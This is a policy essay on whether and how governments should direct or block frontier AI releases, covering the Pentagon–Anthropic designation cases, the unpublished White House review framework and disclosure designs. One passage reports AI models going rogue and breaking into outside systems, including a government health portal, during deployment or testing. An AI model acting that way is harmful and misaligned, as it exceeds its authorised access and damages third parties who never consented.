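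The filing gave the date of the order, the chips and countries it covered, and its immediate effect, according to WorldECR's *New licence requirement may force NVIDIA to ‘transition’ operations out of China*. Nvidia also gave the government's reason, the risk that the Chinese military would obtain the chips, as ITPro's *US imposes sanctions on Nvidia's chip sales in China* reported. Investors therefore learned the order's main terms and stated reason, but not the evidence behind it. The Commerce Department did not publish a general rule on such chips until October.

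US securities law does not require a listed company to announce every important event immediately. The company must describe significant risks in its regular reports, and it may not leave out facts if the omission makes its other statements misleading. In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), the Supreme Court confirmed that silence can be fraud under the main anti-fraud rule only if it makes another statement misleading. Nvidia had just published a forecast that the order made doubtful, so silence would have been risky.

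A company selling shares to the public for the first time has a stricter duty to disclose, because investors can sue if its registration statement omits a fact that the law requires. Anthropic filed confidentially for a listing in June, before it received that month's order. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that the company registered publicly on 26 October with a 335-page document, almost a third of it about risks. In its prospectus, Anthropic described the export restrictions and warned that similar actions could happen again. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*, reports that it also warned of "disproportionate regulatory action" because of its views on AI safety.

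Investors already knew about the June order, so the prospectus revealed little new about it. Securities law would matter more if a government secretly delayed an unreleased model. A developer that depends on that model might have to disclose the delay. Google's parent company, Alphabet, earns most of its money from other businesses and could conclude that the same delay was too small to matter to its investors. A developer with no publicly traded securities may have no duty to tell the public anything.

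The government can also prevent disclosure to investors, because securities rules exclude information that officials have properly classified for national security. Even when a company does have to report a direction, its duty is to explain the financial risk, not to help voters judge whether the direction was sensible. Investor disclosure is a useful fallback, but it would leave many directions secret.

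### The Bank of England before and after 1946

The Bank of England has been a private company and a public institution at different times, which complicates the contrast between the two. Investors founded it in 1694 to lend money to the government, and private shareholders owned it for 252 years. While paying them dividends, it became the government's banker, the country's main issuer of banknotes and a lender to other banks in a crisis.

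Ministers had no general power to direct the Bank of England, but they had plenty of influence over it. Parliament renewed its charter and limited by law how many banknotes it could issue. In the financial panics of 1847, 1857 and 1866, the government wrote to the Bank allowing it to exceed the limit and promising to seek Parliament's approval if it did. In 1917 the Governor, Walter Cunliffe, tried to stop the Treasury from using gold held in Canada, but backed down after Prime Minister David Lloyd George threatened to take over the Bank. In 1936 a later Governor, Montagu Norman, assured ministers that the Bank would follow their wishes as willingly as if the law compelled it.

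Private ownership therefore did not keep the Bank independent. Its main effect was that ministers could get their way without a statute defining their power or making them answerable for using it. A developer that fears losing its contracts or export licences could be in much the same position.

The Act that nationalised the Bank of England in 1946 also gave the Treasury a general power to issue directions to it. Shareholders received government stock that paid the same income as their average dividend over the previous 20 years, so they no longer bore the cost of the state's orders. One could conclude that a government should buy a company before it claims a broad right to run it.

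But in the same section, Parliament also allowed directions to banks that remained privately owned, as long as the Treasury heard the bank's case first. This is a better precedent for AI developers than the general power over the Bank, because it lets the state limit a private company's independence for a public purpose only after hearing from the company.

The Bank also held privileges that no AI developer has. It was the government's banker, and the law protected its position as an issuer of notes. Ministers could reasonably expect obedience in return for these benefits. If a government gave one developer exclusive contracts or guaranteed its debts, the case for a broader power over that company would be stronger.

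## Whether governments should hold the power

Congress has never passed a law designed to let officials stop the release of a particular AI model. The argument for such a law has four premises:

1. Releasing a frontier model can do serious harm to outsiders that is hard to reverse.
2. The developer does not bear all of that harm.
3. The government has information or democratic authority that the developer lacks.
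4. General rules are too slow or too coarse for some cases.

If all four are true, there is a good case for letting officials stop some releases. But that case also depends on officials using the power reasonably well, and many critics doubt that they would.

### Harm to outsiders

Attackers have already used commercial models to do harm. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, cites Anthropic's account that a Chinese state-sponsored group used a model anyone could buy to automate most of an operation against about 30 targets in late 2025.

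Models have also harmed outsiders with no attacker involved. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had gone rogue and attacked Hugging Face, as FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reported. The Institute for Law & AI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* lists later admissions that OpenAI's agents broke into a non-public Australian government health insurance portal, that Google's Gemini hacked three companies during testing, and that Anthropic's Claude models got into other organisations' systems in four cases during tests.

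These incidents show that the danger is real, but many of them do not support giving governments power over public releases. The Google and Anthropic incidents happened during testing, so an order delaying a launch would not have prevented them. A power meant to prevent such accidents would have to cover a developer's own use of its models.

Withholding a model can also do harm. Dean Ball, a former Trump adviser, argues in Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done* that developers need large-scale use to learn which safeguards work, and that defenders benefit from a powerful model only if many of them have it. RUSI adds that attention to frontier models can distract organisations from basic precautions, such as login controls and protection against phishing.

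These are good reasons to keep a delay short. A company that gets a model a month late can usually still fix its software, but nobody can undo the theft of medical records. A longer delay is harder to justify, because attackers may find the same flaws by other means while defenders wait.

### Who pays for the harm

A developer might release a model that it should hold back, because it would not bear all the damage the model could cause. Suppose a release would earn the developer $2 billion but has a 1% chance of causing $500 billion of damage to outsiders. The expected damage is $5 billion. If the company would go bankrupt after paying $100 billion, its own expected cost is at most $1 billion, so it still expects to profit from the release. In practice its expected cost may be lower, because victims would struggle to win a lawsuit against the developer if a criminal had used the model to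 attack them.

Legislators could try to correct this through liability and insurance instead of directions. Ball suggests that developers who pass an independent audit could get some protection from lawsuits, and expects that those who fail would have trouble finding insurance. This would encourage more care, but it would not make a company pay for damage beyond what it and its insurers can afford.

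Outsiders also receive benefits that the developer cannot charge for. If the same release helped software makers prevent $4 billion of other damage, the total benefit would be $6 billion and stopping the model would be a mistake. The developer's profit can therefore overstate or understate the value of a release to society. Officials would have to weigh the benefits of a release as well as its dangers.

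### What the government knows, and whom it represents

Intelligence agencies know things about foreign hackers that companies do not. Ball accepts this, although he thinks those agencies are badly suited to regulating AI developers. Government testers also find flaws that developers have missed. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that the UK's AI Security Institute found.

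But the officials who make these decisions may not have the relevant expertise. Transformer reports that the US testing centre played only a minor part in the decisions about Fable and GPT-5.6. It describes the Fable order as the result of a struggle for influence among people close to the president, including David Sacks, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, White House chief of staff Susie Wiles and several business leaders.

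A defender of the power can reply that an elected government has authority even when it lacks expertise. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank allied with Trump, made a similar argument about military contracts. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, he wrote that "those most accountable to the American people" should set the terms of war, and that a supplier should not have a private veto over lawful operations.

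The argument is weaker for model releases because selling software, unlike waging war, is not the state's job. It also supports a power granted by Congress more strongly than one improvised by officials, since elected representatives normally use statutes to authorise the executive to restrict a business.

### Why general rules may not be enough

Rules about models go out of date quickly. Ball points out that an ability that takes enormous computing power to train today will take much less within 6 to 18 months, so a rule that covers only the most expensive models would soon miss dangerous ones. In June 2026 he thought a government safety standard published the next day might be irrelevant by September.

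One way to avoid this problem is to regulate companies instead of models, so that the rules would not need rewriting every time models improved. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) recommended laws that cover large AI developers as organisations. Ball has since proposed that the government license private auditors, who would check whether each developer follows its own safety plan and examine how it uses AI to build better AI.

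Audits would make careless releases less likely, but a well-run company can still launch a model with a dangerous flaw. Ball also concedes that auditors would at first mainly check companies against the companies' own plans. If an outsider found a serious jailbreak two days after launch and the developer refused to act, an audit regime would offer no immediate remedy unless its designers had planned for that situation.

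Legislators could also write a general rule for this, such as a duty to suspend any model with a proven universal jailbreak, but they could write such rules only for dangers they foresaw. Case-specific orders are therefore most needed in emergencies that nobody anticipated, and much less needed for ordinary launches.

### Retaliation and the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

Officials could use a power over releases to punish a company they dislike. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic is the main evidence for this fear, though it concerned military contracts, not a model's release.

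In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of its Claude models. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. At a meeting on 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers who might let someone sabotage government systems, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide its models without the restrictions.

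Dario Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced the designation and barred anyone who did business with the military from doing any business with Anthropic. He signed formal designations under two statutes on 3 March, and Anthropic challenged them in separate courts.

Judge Rita Lin in California provisionally blocked one of the designations in late March and gave final judgment for Anthropic on 27 August. She found that the government had retaliated against the company for its public criticism, denied it a fair procedure and misapplied the statute. The government's whole rationale was a four-page memo by Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, dated three days after Trump's and Hegseth's announcements. Michael cited the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as one reason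 its risk had grown. Two days after the memo's date, he emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to agreeing on a contract. He had also warned that Anthropic might disable its models during military operations, but the government later backed away from the claim that the company could access a model once the Pentagon had installed it.

The federal appeals court in Washington, DC, upheld the other designation on 25 September by two votes to one. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026) explains how the wording of the two laws led to different results.

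| | California district court | DC appeals court |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Source of the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Conduct covered | Sabotage, malicious functions or other subversion | The same kinds of sabotage, or to "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Must the supplier have a hostile motive? | Yes | No |
| Was it retaliation for speech? | Yes | No, it followed a contract dispute |
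| Did Anthropic need a chance to respond first? | Yes | No, a chance afterwards was enough |

Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the DC Circuit majority, held that Anthropic had manipulated Claude by training it to refuse certain tasks. He found no retaliation because the Pentagon had kept doing business with Anthropic through years of its public advocacy, and excluded it only after it rejected a contract term. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought Congress had meant to stop threats such as foreign sabotage, not a US company that openly builds safety restrictions into its products, according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*.

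On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, 2026). On 18 November, the government urged the court to refuse, arguing that the case raised no legal question of broad importance (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). The designation under the second law remains in force unless a court or the Pentagon changes it.

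Katsas had a point about what prompted Hegseth to act, because Hegseth made a demand about a contract and acted when Anthropic refused. But a contract dispute does not explain why he told the military's suppliers to stop all business with Anthropic, including business unrelated to defence. Michael's complaint about the press is also hard to reconcile with a purely commercial motive. Lin's finding of retaliation therefore looks more convincing as an explanation of the wider campaign, even if the Pentagon had a legitimate reason to stop buying from Anthropic.

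The two rulings show how much depends on a statute's wording. On largely the same facts, officials lost under a law that required an adversary and won under one that covered "any person". Having two laws also helped them because, as Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) observes, the government "only had to win once" to create risks for everyone who relies on Anthropic's models. A new law about AI releases would protect developers less if officials could use a broader law instead.

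The courts also protected Anthropic unevenly while the cases were pending. Lin issued a provisional order within weeks. In April, however, the DC court declined to suspend the other designation, weighing the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with the military during a war. It did not rule on the case until more than six months after Anthropic sued. Ball notes that developers recover much of a frontier model's cost in the few months after its release. A developer that failed to get a provisional order could win its case after six months and still have lost most of the model's value.

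### Whether officials can judge a model

The US testing centre, now called CAISI, has an annual budget of $10 million for the third year running. Its British counterpart gets about eight times as much according to the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026), or almost six times as much according to Transformer. Transformer also reports that the British institute has more than three times the staff. Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican who wants to give the US centre a permanent legal basis, believes it will eventually need closer to $100 million.

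The centre has also had trouble keeping a director. In April the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he started. Transformer reported that people attributed his removal partly to the administration's hostility towards Anthropic. His successor resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST, the centre's parent institute, has filled in since.

In June officials including the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, told the centre to stop publishing its assessments of models while agencies carried out Trump's executive order, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. In early August the administration reportedly finished the last step the order required, but the centre had still not resumed publishing in November.

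The administration has also moved the centre closer to the White House. In October it planned to transfer three senior officials there to work under Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. A White House official said coordination problems with the Commerce Department made the move necessary. Supporters told the Associated Press that the centre might gain prominence and money. Critics worried that officials could alter or mute its findings to suit the technology industry.

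Both could be right. Testers who work near the president have a better chance of being heard than they did in June, but they are less free to report that a favoured company's model is dangerous or that a disfavoured company's model is safe.

Other agencies may lack staff or expertise. The Trump administration cut the staff of CISA, the agency that protects critical infrastructure from cyberattacks, by a third, according to *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026), by the Brennan Center, a liberal legal institute. The center also doubts that the Treasury, which helps run the classified testing process, has enough AI expertise.

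This is a strong objection to having officials approve every model, since they would need to test each one properly and on time. It counts for less against an emergency power, because officials would use it rarely and could rely partly on outside experts' findings. Congress could also fix much of the problem with more funding. Some House members from both parties support that, and City Journal's *Keep the Mission, Expand the Resources* (2026), from the free-market Manhattan Institute, argues that the centre has the right focus but needs more capacity.

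### Favouritism and political conditions

The left-leaning Center for American Progress describes two ways officials could misuse control over access to new models. They could secretly approve the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner for early access before an election and turn down the Democratic National Committee, so that one party campaigns with a better model than the other. A president could also hold back one company's model while letting a rival in which the president's family has invested release its own.

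Both examples are hypothetical, but the GPT-5.6 preview had some of the conditions that would make them possible. The law firm Steptoe noted that the list of about 20 approved organisations was not public and nobody could apply to join it. An excluded company could not find out whether officials had rejected it, or why.

Critics on the right also worry that governments will attach political conditions to a model's release. In *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook*, written for the right-leaning James Madison Institute, Loesel (2026) warns that government checkpoints tend to expand. China began requiring internet platforms to register their algorithms in 2022, and a year later required security assessments for public AI services. Regulators then started withholding approval until a model's answers fitted "core socialist values". Loesel fears that an American administration might first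 ask for protection against cyberweapons and later question why a model disagrees with federal policy. The Center for American Progress similarly fears that officials could secretly demand changes to what a model says before they allow its release.

The comparison with China has limits, because American companies can sue and the First Amendment restricts government control over speech. But a company that needs approval next month may prefer to give in quietly. Two think tanks that otherwise have little in common agree, which suggests that the fear is about the power itself as well as Trump.

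Officials can do more political harm by choosing who gets a model than by delaying it for everyone. A legislature could therefore let them postpone a public release but leave the choice of early users to the developer, as when Anthropic chose its own partners for Project Glasswing. It could also bar officials from setting any conditions about political opinions in a model's answers. Neither rule would stop officials from delaying one company's model to help a competitor.

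### Foreign and open-weight models

How much time a direction can gain depends on how far the American model is ahead of its rivals. In *The Anthropic “Fable” Saga Proves* (Schneier on Security, 2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier advised readers to assume that other frontier models were at most a few months behind Anthropic's, and open-source models less than a year behind. He thought a ban would at best delay the problem.

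Once anyone can download an equally capable model, withholding the American one mostly hurts defenders. A direction to withhold a model is therefore useful for, at most, roughly as long as that model stays ahead of open-weight ones. How long that lasts varies by ability. RUSI found that some open-weight models were closing in on the best closed ones in cybersecurity tests, though closed models were still better at the most difficult kinds of exploitation.

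Repeated directions could also shrink the US government's influence. RUSI expects countries that fear losing access overnight to rely more on open-weight models, many of them Chinese. Singapore's national AI programme already builds on Alibaba's Qwen, the most downloaded family of models on Hugging Face. If customers move to models they run themselves, a later order to an American developer will protect fewer people.

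### Three positions on the power

Loesel opposes giving officials a veto over individual releases. He would keep testing voluntary, with developers sharing their most capable models with the testing centre a few weeks before launch so that agencies can prepare. Ball would rather have licensed private auditors oversee companies permanently. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a Washington Examiner opinion piece from Fathom, an organisation that promotes this idea, makes a similar case. Ball has ties to Fathom and was about to join OpenAI when he wrote, so he had an interest in the outcome, though he also called the government's safety concerns legitimate.

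This position is attractive because it is predictable. A developer knows what it must do, and no official can single it out. But it leaves the government with no lawful response when a company refuses to withdraw a clearly dangerous model. Loesel's plan works as long as developers cooperate, as they mostly have so far, but an emergency power is meant for cases where a developer refuses.

The Center for American Progress wants Congress to let the president restrict a model temporarily. Officials would have to disclose the restriction, courts could review it, and Congress might be able to override it. These safeguards would apply whichever law officials used and would cover open-weight models. Although the think tank strongly criticises Trump, it accepts that the restrictions on Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have imposed them. Anthropic, which has been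 the target of an improvised power to block models, also favours a statutory power to block unsafe ones.

A temporary power suits the emergencies that general rules handle worst. But it may not stay temporary, and the pause in the testing centre's publications is a small example of this. Congress would need to set an end date that officials cannot extend on their own.

Routine approval is the most far-reaching option. The Brennan Center says Congress could create and fund an independent authority to test advanced models and potentially license them. It would examine every covered model, so a review would not imply that a company was under suspicion, and it could stop a dangerous model before anyone used it. Its staff would also gain experience that officials who intervene once or twice a year never get.

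Such a power would hold back the many models that turn out to be safe. Ball complains that nobody, including the administration, knew in June what a developer had to do to get a powerful model approved, and that officials without a standard will keep saying no. He adds that companies are building data centres for customers around the world, and could not pay for them by serving only a hundred approved firms. A well-funded authority with published standards and strict deadlines could avoid some of these problems, but the United States does not have one.

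For now the evidence favours a temporary power. The four premises make a good case for stopping an exceptional release, but a much weaker one for making every developer wait, and the testing centre could not handle routine approval with its present resources. The case for licensing could become stronger if models became so dangerous that a single release might cause a catastrophe before officials could react.

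### If Congress refuses to grant the power

Refusing to create a formal power would not have kept the government out of release decisions in 2026. Officials objected to wider access to Mythos, used export controls to shut down Fable and asked OpenAI to restrict GPT-5.6, all without a law written for the purpose. Hegseth's threat to use the Defense Production Act shows that another old statute might be used to force access to a model. In May, Loesel presented voluntary testing as the alternative to a veto, but a month later the Commerce Department showed that it could stop a model anyway. For Loesel to get the result he wants, Congress would have to forbid such uses of existing laws as well as decline to pass a new one.

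Officials may still have held back because they lacked a clear legal power. The White House publicly denied that OpenAI needed its permission, and both the Fable shutdown and the GPT-5.6 preview ended within three weeks. Nobody outside the government knows whether legal doubts were a reason. With an explicit statute, officials might have intervened more often and kept restrictions in place for longer.

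Congress would therefore gain most by making a new power exclusive, so that officials could stop a release only under its conditions. This follows Salib and Skinner's reasoning about central banks, where a narrow formal override can displace private pressure. An exclusive power would have prevented the Commerce Department from using export law in June. Officials' informal requests would be harder to prevent, because a developer that wants government contracts has little reason to report them.

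## Whether directions must be published

In June 2026, Trump ordered a voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models. The White House finished it by the deadline of 1 August but then declined to publish it. The framework is a set of general rules, not a direction to one company, but most of the arguments about whether directions should be public have come up in the dispute over it.

### The unpublished framework

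Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft before the deadline. Forlini reported that officials presented the framework on 4 August to a larger group of invited companies, including Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft and some smaller firms. People familiar with the meeting told Semafor that officials said the text would stay private, but that the White House would hold a public event later that month to promote it.

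Most of what outsiders know about the framework's contents comes from people briefed at these meetings. They told Axios that it covers closed-source models that have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either condition. During the government's review, a developer must limit which of its employees can use the model, keep it in a high-security environment and log who has access.

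*Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reports that officials generally left smaller and open-source companies out of the discussions. Some of these companies fear that the framework will entrench closed models that count as "government-approved", according to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Fortune, 2026).

According to The Daily Signal, defenders of the secrecy cited national security and said the document will keep changing. The second reason is weak, because agencies often publish rules and revise them later. The first is a good reason to keep part of the scheme secret, since Trump's order requires the tests of models' hacking abilities to be classified. Neil Chilson, who heads AI policy at the Abundance Institute, a think tank, accepted that there might be good reasons to classify the tests but saw "no good reason to hide how the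 program works". TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* quoted a White House spokesperson who did not rely on classification and who said, "Just because things are unclassified, that doesn’t mean we are going to broadcast them".

On 9 September, 28 organisations, including Public Citizen on the left and Americans for Prosperity on the right, asked Trump to release the framework. In their letter, which Americans for Responsible Innovation published as *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), they accepted that the government might withhold some portions, but insisted on seeing the standards, requirements, structure and operational details.

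Democrats in Congress had already asked about the rules. On 4 August five senators sent the administration nine questions, reproduced in *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, 2026). They asked about the standards for restricting a model, the legal authority for doing so, and how a company could appeal. They requested an unclassified answer within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary. Gold (2026) reports in *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* that two Democratic senators wrote again in early October to ask how much the industry had influenced the framework. Hendrix and Jackson (2026) point out in *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* that such letters will be harder to ignore after 3 January 2027, when Democrats take control of both chambers and gain the power to subpoena.

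Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, requested the framework on 7 August under the Freedom of Information Act, which entitles anyone to federal records unless an exemption applies, and sued four agencies on 1 September. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) explains that the group supports rigorous testing of frontier models but thinks Americans should not have to trust that this administration is acting in good faith. The government soon released 132 pages but redacted so much that readers learned little beyond the names of two officials involved, according to *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026).

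On 30 October the government listed 30 more records and withheld all of them in full. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarises the list:

| Record | Pages | Date in 2026 | Grounds for withholding |
|---|---|---|---|
| The framework | 7 | 31 July | National security, a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information, and privileged internal advice |
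| A draft executive order, cited as the record on legal authority | 7 | 24 May | Privileged internal advice |
| 28 messages to AI developers about trusted partners | 46 | 25 June to 17 September | National security, the 2015 law, and confidential business information |

Protect Democracy's *Combined FOIA Requests* (2026) asked for any part that officials could reasonably separate from the secret material, as the Act provides. The government replied that there was none. This is hard to believe of the framework, since officials had described it at a meeting with companies and the press reported its definition of a covered model the same day. But an anonymous leak does not oblige the government to confirm what leaked, and judges usually defer to officials on national security.

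Since *NLRB v. Sears, Roebuck & Co.* (1975), US courts have not let agencies use the exemption for internal advice to hide the rules they actually apply. Judges call such hidden rules "secret law". That precedent might remove one of the three grounds for withholding the framework, but it would not affect the national security ground.

In the list, the government described the 28 messages as identifying partners "cleared" for early access to a model, according to Bot Mutiny's summary. The earliest message is dated the day before OpenAI began its restricted preview of GPT-5.6. The government also said the names came from confidential customer lists, which fits OpenAI's account that it proposed names and officials gave feedback. White House officials had denied approving companies' partners, but clearing partners is close to approving them, even if OpenAI proposed the names.

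By early December, news outlets had not reported a release of the framework or a court ruling. The White House has been more open about its September accord with six technology companies. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that on 3 December the White House announced deadlines for the companies to hire auditors and set up internal controls.

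### Secret rules and secret orders

In *The Morality of Law* (1964), the legal philosopher Lon Fuller listed eight ways to fail at making law, one of which is to keep the rules from the people who must follow them. He thought laws should be published even though, as he conceded, most people never read statutes. He reasoned that a few people will study the rules of their trade and others will follow their example, that the public can criticise only the rules it knows about, and that without publication nobody can check whether officials follow their own rules.

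Only part of this argument applies to a direction. Fuller distinguished law from managerial direction, in which a superior tells a subordinate what to do. The subordinate has to know about the order to obey it, but nobody else does. Anthropic could comply with the June order whether or not anyone else had heard of it. But the public's ability to criticise officials and check their conduct matters as much for a single order as for a general rule.

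Secret rules and secret directions also cause different problems. If the rules are secret, a developer can't predict whether officials will object to a launch. Publishing only the rules lets developers plan, but outsiders can't tell whether officials treated two similar models alike. In June 2026 Anthropic disclosed a direction, but the public had no published standard to compare it with. Publishing every future direction would not solve that problem unless the government also published its criteria.

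Christopher Kutz's *Secret Law and the Value of Publicity* (2009) responded to the discovery that the US Justice Department had written secret legal opinions on torture and surveillance. He thought secret law obviously damaged democratic accountability, but he also saw another fault in it. He argued that law helps people understand where they stand in relation to the state, and that a law they can't know about can't do this.

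His argument applies most clearly to a direction's existence and legal basis. A business that loses access to a model needs to know whether to complain to the developer, sue the government or ask Congress to change the law. The argument has little force for technical evidence such as a working jailbreak, which isn't law and which nobody needs to see to understand their rights.

Developers have reason to treat the voluntary framework as binding, because Kessler, who heads the export control bureau, warned in July that declining to take part might have consequences. Developers outside the briefings can't find out what they should be doing. The administration could argue that a voluntary framework binds nobody and so can't be secret law, which would be convincing if developers could decline without consequences.

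### Arguments for publication

Congress needs to know how the executive uses its existing powers before it can decide whether to extend or limit them. The coalition made this point about the framework, which legislators would want to read before writing a statute on the same subject. Officials could brief legislators in confidence, but that would not help the courts. Courts can review a decision only if someone challenges it, and a company can't challenge its removal from a list of trusted partners if it doesn't know it was removed.

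Publication also makes it riskier for officials to abuse their power to give directions. Marcus quotes Deana El-Mallawany, Protect Democracy's lead counsel, who calls secret regulation "fertile ground for corruption and autocratic abuse". Published reasons would make favouritism between developers easier to spot.

The duty to put reasons in writing has some value even before anyone publishes them, although officials can write a respectable reason for a bad decision. The Pentagon's memo about Anthropic's hostility in the press helped the company prove retaliation in California. If the memo's author had made the complaint by phone, the judge would have had much less evidence.

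Publishing directions could also help customers, rivals and allied governments plan. The five senators warned that businesses may avoid building American models into important systems if the government can cut off access without notice under unpublished rules. They noted that the share price of one Chinese AI developer roughly doubled after the June order. Conner (2026) adds in *The Many Open Questions* that the secrecy has left it unclear whether the framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

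This is a better argument for publishing the rules than for publishing orders, because investors and customers reacted to an order they knew about. The share price is also weak evidence, since many things affect it. In June, businesses mostly lacked a way to tell which model might be next and how long a suspension would last. A published order would have helped them only if it had included the conditions for lifting it.

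### Arguments for secrecy

The best reason for secrecy is that disclosure can help attackers. If officials announce that they withdrew a model because someone found a way around its safeguards, attackers know there is a method to look for. Even with that model offline, the method may work on other models, and the flaws it exposed in banks' or hospitals' software may still be unpatched. This justifies withholding the method and the unpatched flaws, but rarely the fact that officials issued a direction. Attackers already assume that every model can be jailbroken, so they learn little from hearing that one has been.

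A government could announce that it has issued a direction without revealing the technical details, much as Google's Project Zero now does when it reports software flaws. Project Zero, a team that hunts for such flaws, normally gives a product's maker 90 days to fix a flaw before it publishes the details. In July 2025 it began a trial in which it also announces, within about a week, that it has reported a flaw. It names the maker, the product and the deadline, but gives no technical information.

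Publication might also help foreign governments. An announcement that a company has built a model too dangerous to release would show spies where to find something worth stealing. Detailed thresholds might also reveal which attacks the government thinks it can't yet withstand. The first risk is small, because foreign intelligence services would take an interest in the leading American developers anyway. The second is more serious, but De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, points out that export rules have long dealt with it. The government published the strength of encryption that needed a licence and kept its methods of assessment classified. For AI, it could publish the kinds of ability that trigger a review and classify the tests. Keeping the tests secret would also prevent developers from training their models to pass them.

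A direction may also contain trade secrets. If officials block a model before its launch, an announcement could reveal to rivals what the developer has built and when it hoped to sell it. A list of trusted partners would also reveal some of the developer's customers. These are reasons to redact some details or delay publication until launch, but the partners' names should not stay secret indefinitely, because officials have the most room for favouritism when choosing them. The government could publish the selection criteria and the number of partners at once, then name the partners when the model goes on general sale. Partners with a sound reason to stay anonymous, such as a power company that fears attack, could ask for an exception.

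The last argument against publication is that companies will stop cooperating. Developers currently let government testers examine unreleased models with the safeguards off, and Amazon told a cabinet secretary about its worries in June. The developers and Amazon might have shared less if they had expected to set off a public dispute. The government can reduce this risk by protecting what companies tell it and publishing only what it orders. Secrecy can also discourage cooperation. Industry sources told Semafor that firms left out of the August briefing might not submit their models for review because they did not know enough about the process. If cooperation depends on companies' good will, Congress can require it, as it does for many other dangerous products.

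These objections mostly concern technical evidence, customers' names and the timing of an announcement. The arguments for publication mostly concern a direction's existence, terms and reasons. A legislature can therefore meet many of both sides' concerns by treating the four levels separately.

### Designs for partial or delayed disclosure

The simplest compromise is to announce a direction immediately and publish the sensitive details later. De Mooy proposes that whenever a review ends in a restriction, the government should promptly notify the public and state its basis. She would let it classify particular technical findings, but not the existence, length or outcome of a review. However, officials who decide for themselves when secrecy is no longer needed can keep postponing publication, as British ministers could under the old telecoms law. A statute could set a publication date and require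 officials to get a judge's approval for any delay. De Mooy would add consequences for missing a reporting duty, such as automatic notice to an inspector general or to Congress and, after repeated failures, the expiry of the power.

Confidential reports to legislators protect secrets better, but they can leave the legislators unable to act. In May 2011 Senator Ron Wyden, a member of the Senate intelligence committee, warned that Americans would be stunned and angry to learn how the government had secretly interpreted the Patriot Act, but he could not tell them what the interpretation was. They found out two years later, when Edward Snowden leaked a court order for the phone records of millions of Verizon customers.

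Congress responded in 2015 with a rule that separates law from facts. The government must review the surveillance court's significant legal interpretations for release, and if it can't publish an opinion, it must publish a summary of the interpretation. The same rule would suit directions about AI. The draft executive order that officials are withholding from Protect Democracy apparently discusses legal authority, and such discussion seldom needs to reveal anything about a model's weaknesses.

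A judge can check claims of secrecy more independently than a minister can. In Apple's case, British judges read the government's evidence and rejected its argument for hiding the existence of the proceedings. But courts depend on someone to argue the other side, and a developer that fears bad publicity might also prefer secrecy. Neither party would then represent the public. The 2015 law lets the surveillance court appoint outside lawyers to address this kind of problem, and a court reviewing AI directions would need them too.

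De Mooy also wants yearly figures on how many models the government has reviewed, how long the reviews took and what it decided. Totals work well when there are thousands of cases, but there are only a handful of frontier developers. If the government reported one direction in a year, insiders might be able to guess the company, while everyone else would learn almost nothing about whether the direction was justified. Yearly figures would be more useful for reviews, which will probably be more common than directions, and for checking that officials had announced every direction.

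Finally, the law can let the recipient speak about a direction. This requires nothing of the government and doesn't depend on officials' honesty. The public learned of the June order this way. However, a developer will give its own version of events, and may say nothing if it fears retaliation. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* notes that neither the government nor a developer has to reveal even that a review took place. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, chose to disclose that his company had submitted its Astra model, but another company could stay silent. The framework was also expected to contain nondisclosure terms, according to Axios. A right to speak would have to override such terms, at least for the existence of a direction and its legal basis, or officials could remove that right by contract.

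### What the government could have published in June

The order against Anthropic is a useful test because so much about it later became public. The table shows one reasonable timetable.

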